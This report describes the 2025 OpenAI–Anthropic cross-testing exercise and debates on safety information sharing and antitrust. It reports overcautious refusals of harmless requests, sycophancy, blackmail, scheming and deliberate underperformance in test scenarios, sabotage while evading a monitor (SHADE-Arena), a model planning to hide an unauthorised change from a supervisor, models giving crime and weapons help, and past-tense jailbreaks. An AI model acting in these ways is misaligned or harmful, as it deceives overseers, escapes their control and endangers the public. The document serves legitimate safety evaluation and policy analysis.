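The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, according to Bowman and colleagues. Neither report mentions a right to block the other company's findings or lists any changes made after the exchange.

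Every model in the exercise was already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect a release. OpenAI was then weeks away from launching GPT-5, and a rival's test of that model would have been much more useful.

### What Anthropic found

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user and invented difficult situations. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and the standard Claude Opus 4 graded them.

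o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with crimes when their standing instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on attacking sporting events and making drugs, often after a single direct request. All the models except o3 struggled with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and even o3 sometimes went along with a simulated user's delusions. o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, which it did in about 4 percent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

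In a second Anthropic test, an automated investigator made many short attempts to get harmful answers from each model, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. So o3's earlier lead depended on the kind of test, even though Anthropic ran both.

Only one of Anthropic's main tests, SHADE-Arena, clearly measured capability. It requires a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a second model detecting the sabotage. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. But Anthropic's software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini in particular. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the models' basic ability to work with this software. OpenAI's low scores are therefore weak evidence that its models couldn't sabotage a task.

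### What OpenAI found

The Claude models were very good at following the deploying business's instructions when a user tried to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of guarding a password.

Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 seemed to do slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on a jailbreak test with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions. One of the simplest disguises put the question in the past tense. When a user asked what the most effective tactics for promoting racism had been "in the past", Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered, but o3 did not.

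But when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone.

Even a few such mistakes can change the main score a lot, because it counts only the worst tenth of the attempts. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 5 percent of safe answers as harmful, or about one of the 20 versions of each question. Nearly all of these errors would land in the worst tenth, so a model that had never failed would get only about half marks.

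OpenAI also ran each model 100 times in each of 13 scenarios that tempted it to lie, cheat or, in at least one case, deliberately underperform. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did poorly. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall, but warned that a few scenarios could dominate the averages. For example, a model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7 percent, the same as a model that schemed in about one of every 13 runs in every scenario.

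### Is it better to refuse or to guess?

Without web search, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave many more false answers. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, though the older GPT-4o did best.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. As a made-up example, suppose half of the answers each of two models gives are right. Out of 100 questions, a model that declines 70 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that declines 10 gives 45 of each. The model that answers more questions is more useful to someone who can quickly check the answers, but the one that declines more is better for someone who will act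 on them unchecked, if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty. That is plausible, but these scores can't establish it. A model with that awareness should be right more often on the questions it answers than it would have been on those it declines. Sonnet 4 declined 81 percent of the questions about music and still got only a quarter of the rest right. Testers could have settled the matter by making the models answer the questions they had declined and comparing the two success rates.

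### Who had the home advantage?

Both companies ran their tests with software and graders they had developed around their own models, but in several cases this favored the other company's models.

| What the tester did | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic made models write tool commands as plain text, in a format tuned for Claude | Hurt OpenAI's models; GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 percent of transcripts |
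| Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults | Hurt Claude |
| OpenAI replayed conversations in which people had tricked its own models | Hurt OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI used factual questions chosen to be hard for ChatGPT | Hurt OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI's grader often misjudged tactful refusals | Hurt Claude |
| OpenAI left out "developer messages", a kind of instruction that Claude lacks | Hurt OpenAI's models; with them, o3 scored above 98 percent on a test where it had to withhold answers from a maths student |

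The size of most of these effects is unknown, so nobody can simply subtract them. Anthropic also had to alter its blackmail scenarios before it could test o3 and o4-mini. In the altered versions, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent, but these rates aren't comparable with those for the other models.

Anthropic also used Claude to grade the models, including Claude models. The grader usually couldn't see which model it was grading, though it might have recognized Claude's style. It rated o3 highly, so any favoritism toward Claude can't have been overwhelming.

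The companies had unequal access too. OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning at length, while Anthropic had to leave out every test that needed a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, because the model didn't work with Anthropic's software.

Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. Neither could establish how well the other's models would perform with the best prompts and tools, a limitation that matters most when testing what a model can't do. A future exercise could partly solve this by letting each developer adapt the tester's software to its own model before the test, without seeing the questions. The developer would have a strong incentive to fix a broken tool format, but less incentive to help its model do well on a test of sabotage.

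### What did the companies learn?

OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic new evidence about how well Claude resists manipulation and follows instructions. Anthropic also found faults in its own testing tools when it ran them on unfamiliar models. Its automated user often failed to set up the complicated scenarios meant to reveal deception and self-preservation, and its grader lost track of what the model had done. Bowman and colleagues therefore published no scores for those two behaviors.

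OpenAI mostly reports that Anthropic's findings matched problems it was already working on. That is useful confirmation, but a developer would probably say this even if some of the findings had surprised it. OpenAI valued the tests on subjects it had paid less attention to, such as whether a model will leak evidence of wrongdoing to journalists. It also wanted more standard software for running tests, and thought government institutes such as AISI could help.

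Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them. But developers can train their models on published tests, so private tests by a rival would still have some value.

The public learned more than it would have from either company's own system cards. Anthropic published a redacted example of GPT-4.1 describing how to turn anthrax into a weapon, and OpenAI published Opus 4's plans for hiding an unauthorised change from a supervisor. The reports contain enough embarrassing material to show that the two companies didn't simply praise each other, though the risk of retaliation gave both a reason to be lenient.

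The findings also had commercial uses. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented them as help for businesses choosing a model, close to the kind of comparison the companies had warned against. In its report, OpenAI repeatedly promoted GPT-5, launched that month, as an improvement on the models Anthropic had criticised. Anthropic likewise reported progress on misuse in its new Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company had tested the other's new model as part of the exercise.

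### The dispute over access

On August 1, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, which forbid customers from reverse-engineering Claude or using it to develop competing products.

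OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard". Anthropic promised to keep providing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise.

Nothing public contradicts them, but the dispute exposed two weaknesses in the arrangement. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would allow safety comparisons, but coding comparisons could help OpenAI build a better competitor. Both use the same interface, so Anthropic would have trouble telling them apart. A tester that relies on a competitor's goodwill for access can also lose that access over an unrelated dispute.

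### Has anyone repeated it?

By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have published results from a second round, and no similar exchange with Google, Meta or xAI was publicly known.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to stress-test each other's models before the security incidents of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on September 21, 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Like the 2025 exercise, it would have left out unreleased models.

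Accounts differ on what happened next. Mint described the talks as still under way, as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* relayed a summary of the reporting in which the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". That version is second-hand but fits The Information's headline better.

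Under the proposed terms, neither company would have kept the other's data. This would make it harder to train a cheaper model on a rival's answers. Ehsan considers this practice, called distillation, one of the obstacles to such deals. But the answers are also evidence, and if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts in 2025, nobody could have checked whether GPT-4.1 really gave the answers in Anthropic's report. A neutral body could keep a sealed copy instead.

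Elon Musk has proposed a broader arrangement, in which leading developers would review each other's most advanced models before release and governments would step in if a company ignored serious concerns. He described it in a July interview, reported in CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. In September, he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies as participants, but conceded that xAI's rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Testing before release would make the results much more useful, but it would also give competitors an early look at each new product.

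For now, outside evaluators do much of the work that rivals might have done. ITPro reports that these evaluators at OpenAI can get unfinished models, source code and training data. OpenAI would probably not show any of those to Anthropic.

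## What else do rival developers share, and what holds them back?

Rivals that won't open their systems to each other can still pass on warnings. Six American developers have had a formal channel for this since March 2025, when they signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information that they may share:

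- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is responsible and how they work
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, or a model's ability to act on its own

Sharing is voluntary. Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by helping to notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Firms now send reports through a confidential system that the Forum built to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Recipients may use them only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, including better tests, stronger safeguards and extra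 training to close a known gap. The Forum has not said publicly whether each report goes to all six firms, whether it names the sender, or how quickly anyone has to act on it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories and that this had helped them make their models safer. They had also used the agreement to develop test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

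Outsiders can verify almost none of this. The update gives no counts, dates or cases, so the six firms could have exchanged five reports or 500, and one firm could have sent most of them. Its examples of what members actually shared are vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and none is a warning about a dangerous ability. Outsiders also can't tell whether a report ever delayed a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already called the details of the agreement's use unclear. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category and the typical time between a discovery and a warning without helping an attacker.

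### Should one firm warn another?

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can break into industrial control systems, an ability its testers missed until they gave the model a better tool. Developer B is about to release a similar model. If A warns B, B can run the same test and add safeguards.

Suppose B's model has a 20 percent chance of causing a serious incident without the warning and a 5 percent chance with it. An incident would cost A $50 million, because customers would lose trust in the whole industry. The warning is therefore worth 0.15 × $50 million, or $7.5 million, to A.

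But the warning also costs A something:

- **Lost advantage, $4 million.** B learns what A's model can do, and security firms would pay for that ability.
- **Legal exposure, $3 million.** The warning is a written record that A knew its own model was dangerous, and A's lawyers have to check that sending it is legal.
- **Copying, $3 million.** B can build on the tool that drew out the ability.

These add up to $10 million, so A loses $2.5 million by warning B and will probably stay silent. If an incident would cost everyone else $1 billion, A's silence costs them $150 million on average.

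All of these figures are invented, but they show how different remedies could change A's choice.

| What changes | Cost to A | Benefit to A | Does A warn B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $7.5 million | No |
| A new law removes the legal exposure | $7 million | $7.5 million | Yes, barely |
| A neutral body hides A's name, which halves the lost advantage and cuts the legal exposure to $1 million | $6 million | $7.5 million | Yes |
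| B will repay the favor, with a 25 percent chance of a later warning worth $12 million | $10 million | $10.5 million | Yes, barely |

Reciprocity works only if A expects enough in return, which in this example means at least a 21 percent chance of a useful warning. A developer far ahead of its rivals might not expect that, although its warnings would be the most valuable.

Anonymity also makes reciprocity harder, because B can't return the favor to a sender it can't identify. The neutral body could keep a private tally and cut off members that never contribute, but that would withhold safety warnings from firms that may need them. And with six members, the sender is easy to guess. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries and compares design choices, including anonymity. In American aviation, NASA removes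 identifying details from pilots' reports of their own mistakes before sharing them, which works much better with thousands of pilots than it would with six companies.

A could reduce the risk of copying by telling B which ability to test for and keeping the tool to itself. But B might then test without a good enough tool, find nothing and conclude that its model is safe.

B may not want the warning, because once it has one, it can no longer tell a court that it didn't know. The Forum concedes that sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear penalties, liability or a loss of competitive position, and it advises against rules under which a shared report triggers a duty to tell a regulator. Avoiding such rules would encourage firms to be candid with each other, but the regulator could be the last to find out. Firms have some reason to fear penalties. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put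 OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed.

Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that intellectual property concerns must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks from governments and the public. It is harder to insist that developers share this information with rivals, which have more to gain than governments do from copying.

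### Four other designs

| Design | What each side learns | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral body collects evidence from every firm and publishes a combined report | The body sees private evidence; rivals and the public see its conclusions | Yes, METR did this with four developers in early 2026 |
| Firms share test sets and open-source tools | How to run a test, but not how other firms' models did | Yes, through the Forum's test data and AISI's free testing software, Inspect |
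| One firm tests another's model in a secure enclave | A score | Not between rivals, as far as is publicly known; Google's pilot used outside evaluators |
| A government clearing house collects reports and alerts those affected | Whatever the agency passes on | Yes for software flaws, but not for test results |

A combined report hides individual firms' scores less well than it seems to. Suppose four developers submit their scores on a hacking test, and the neutral body publishes only the average, 30 percent. A developer that scored 10 percent can work out that the other three averaged about 37 percent. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's exact score.

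Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies hope to launch a more ambitious neutral body by early 2027, without government oversight. They modeled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify auditors. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners have not decided whether it should run its own tests. Even if it does not, common test standards would make the three companies' results much easier to compare.

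The Forum's rules let members use shared information to create training data that closes a safety gap. This is a sensible use, but training on data made from a shared test set makes the set unreliable as a test. To prevent this, members could set aside half of each set for testing only.

One advantage of sealed testing between rivals is that the tester could not train its own model on the answers if the enclave graded them and released only the score. Even the score would reveal something about a competitor's product, so the two firms might agree to release only whether the model had crossed a threshold.

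The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass information about AI security threats to operators of critical infrastructure. A related scheme called Gold Eagle began in July 2026 under a separate executive order. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), AI companies, utilities, banks and government engineers are to use it to confirm, rank and fix software flaws without duplicating each other's work.

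If a new model found 200 flaws, Gold Eagle could help get them fixed without anyone learning how many attempts the model needed or what they cost. That would help defenders but give rival developers little evidence about the model. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the government had not said which agency would run the scheme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Participation is voluntary, and the 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

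### Sharing before a model exists

All of these designs cover models that developers have already trained. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers disclose some facts earlier, including when training will start and end, how much computing it will use, what the training data contains and what abilities they expect the model to have. Developers would also disclose who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. A developer that had to name the testing period months in advance might find it harder to offer as little time as SecureBio got with Astra.

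Belfield also points out that outsiders can check these facts against each other. Suppose a developer plans to use 10^27 operations on 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40 percent of the time. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second, so training should take about 145 days. If the developer has told the government that training will take 60 days, one of the figures is wrong, or another data center is involved.

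A forecast of a model's abilities would be useful even if it were wrong. If a developer predicts that its model will solve 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the model solves 60 percent, the government learns that the developer doesn't understand its training process well enough to predict dangerous abilities, which the government couldn't learn from the final score alone.

Developers object that start dates and computing budgets reveal their costs and likely release dates. Belfield would weigh that harm against the public benefit of each item, then have some items published and others shared only with a trusted body, such as the home government.

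Governments have tried much more limited versions of what Belfield proposes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold.

The earlier *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers should also report risks to each other, since one company's discovery might lead another to change its safety thresholds. Training plans, though, are safer to share with a government than with a competitor.

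### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes can compare rivals' models without the rivals exchanging anything. For *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 2024), US AISI and UK AISI compared o1 with other OpenAI models and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave OpenAI the findings before it released o1.

o1 is now long out of date, but the exercise shows why a second institute is useful. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best of the other models solved 35 percent. On the British institute's easier "apprentice" tasks, o1 solved 36 percent and the best of the others solved 46 percent. Either institute alone might have given the wrong impression of how o1 compared with its rivals. The American gap was only 18 tasks to 14, so luck could explain it. The version they tested also had trouble using tools, and both institutes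 adapted their software to help it recover from errors.

The institutes ran separate tests and did not always publish the same things. The British institute withheld its biology findings, so readers could not compare the two countries' results on that subject.

Other allied governments have since run joint tests through an international network of institutes, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents. American and Chinese government institutes are not publicly known to have tested a frontier model together. They could start with the same open-weight model rather than either country's best, testing it on harmless tasks and comparing their methods without revealing any weights.

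### What does competition law allow?

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety counts for little in that weighing.

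The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar technical exchanges about AI should also be fairly safe, while discussions of abilities, investment and release dates are legally riskier. The table applies that distinction to the kinds of evidence that developers might share.

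| What rivals exchange or agree | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or signs of an attack | Low | It resembles the cyber threat data covered in 2014 |
| An account of a past incident | Low | It helps others defend themselves and reveals little about future products |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Medium | They show what a competitor will soon be able to sell |
| Training dates and computing budgets | High | They reveal costs and likely release dates |
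| A joint delay | Highest | A court may see it as an agreement to limit output |

Evidence of a capability is therefore riskier to share than a jailbreak. This may be one reason the Forum's update gives no example of a shared warning about a dangerous ability.

Having a neutral body combine the evidence doesn't remove the legal risk either. *Uptick In DOJ Antitrust Division Statements Of Interest* (Bensur, 2026) reports that the DOJ told a court in February not to assume that exchanges of competitors' data are harmless. The DOJ has taken the same view even when the data is aggregated and anonymous. The February case concerned frozen potatoes, but the DOJ's reasoning could apply to any industry with few competitors. In the European Union, officials may not need to prove an agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a senior Commission official said an exchange of information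 could be enough in cases about pricing algorithms.

American companies have little official guidance to rely on. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement in a DOJ announcement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*. By October the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance, and the head of its antitrust division had offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

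Lawyers and companies disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. Just Security quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation by competitors and had not discussed how to counter it. But The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

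Both positions are plausible, since sharing a jailbreak is probably legal already, but a researcher who has to wait weeks for a lawyer to confirm that may not bother. Official guidance would help, though it wouldn't bind state officials or stop private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on one such lawsuit, which claims that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development.

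A bill now before Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would give companies more certainty by exempting exchanges of information about serious AI security risks from antitrust law. To qualify, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and had essentially no other purpose. A company receiving information would also need internal controls on how its staff use it.

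The bill would also allow joint delays if the companies notify the DOJ first. But it would exempt those notices from public records requests, so people might never learn that several companies had held back a model or why. The companies could publish a summary of the risk after dealing with it, but the bill doesn't require them to. 김 reported in September, in *오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중*, that the exemption had gone into the annual defense bill and that it was unlikely to pass in 2026.

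### Will firms coordinate against outsiders?

Critics fear that companies will use safety cooperation to keep competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

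The worry is reasonable, because the clearest public example of sharing through the Forum is directed at outsiders. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect Chinese developers' distillation of their models. Distillation can produce a capable model without the original's safeguards, so detecting it has a security purpose. But US officials estimate that distillation also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Under the bill, a company would have to prove that protecting this income was at most an insubstantial part of its purpose, which could be hard.

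Standards can exclude competitors in less obvious ways. The planned standards body would probably not evaluate Meta or many open-weight developers at first, but it might hold them to its rules later. If it designed its tests for models that run only on the developer's own servers, an open-weight model could fail no matter how weak its dangerous abilities were.

Companies could also agree to do too little. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI standards body would be in similar legal trouble if its members agreed not to run or publish more than the minimum set of tests.

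Supporters reply that companies can share warnings without discussing prices, customers or release dates. The bill's protection for sharing information would be open to small developers as well as large ones, and it explicitly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of cost information. Just Security argues that these limits make abuse highly unlikely, though its writers disclose that they helped to shape the bill. The exclusions don't cover the separate provision on joint delays, where the risk of abuse is greatest. Companies that delay jointly would still have to prove a security purpose, and the DOJ could ask a court to stop them.

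The argument for cooperation is strongest for narrow warnings that reach every affected developer. The Forum currently excludes startups and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. If its members find a jailbreak that also works on a startup's model, they have no good safety reason to withhold it from the startup, and they would lose very little by sharing it.
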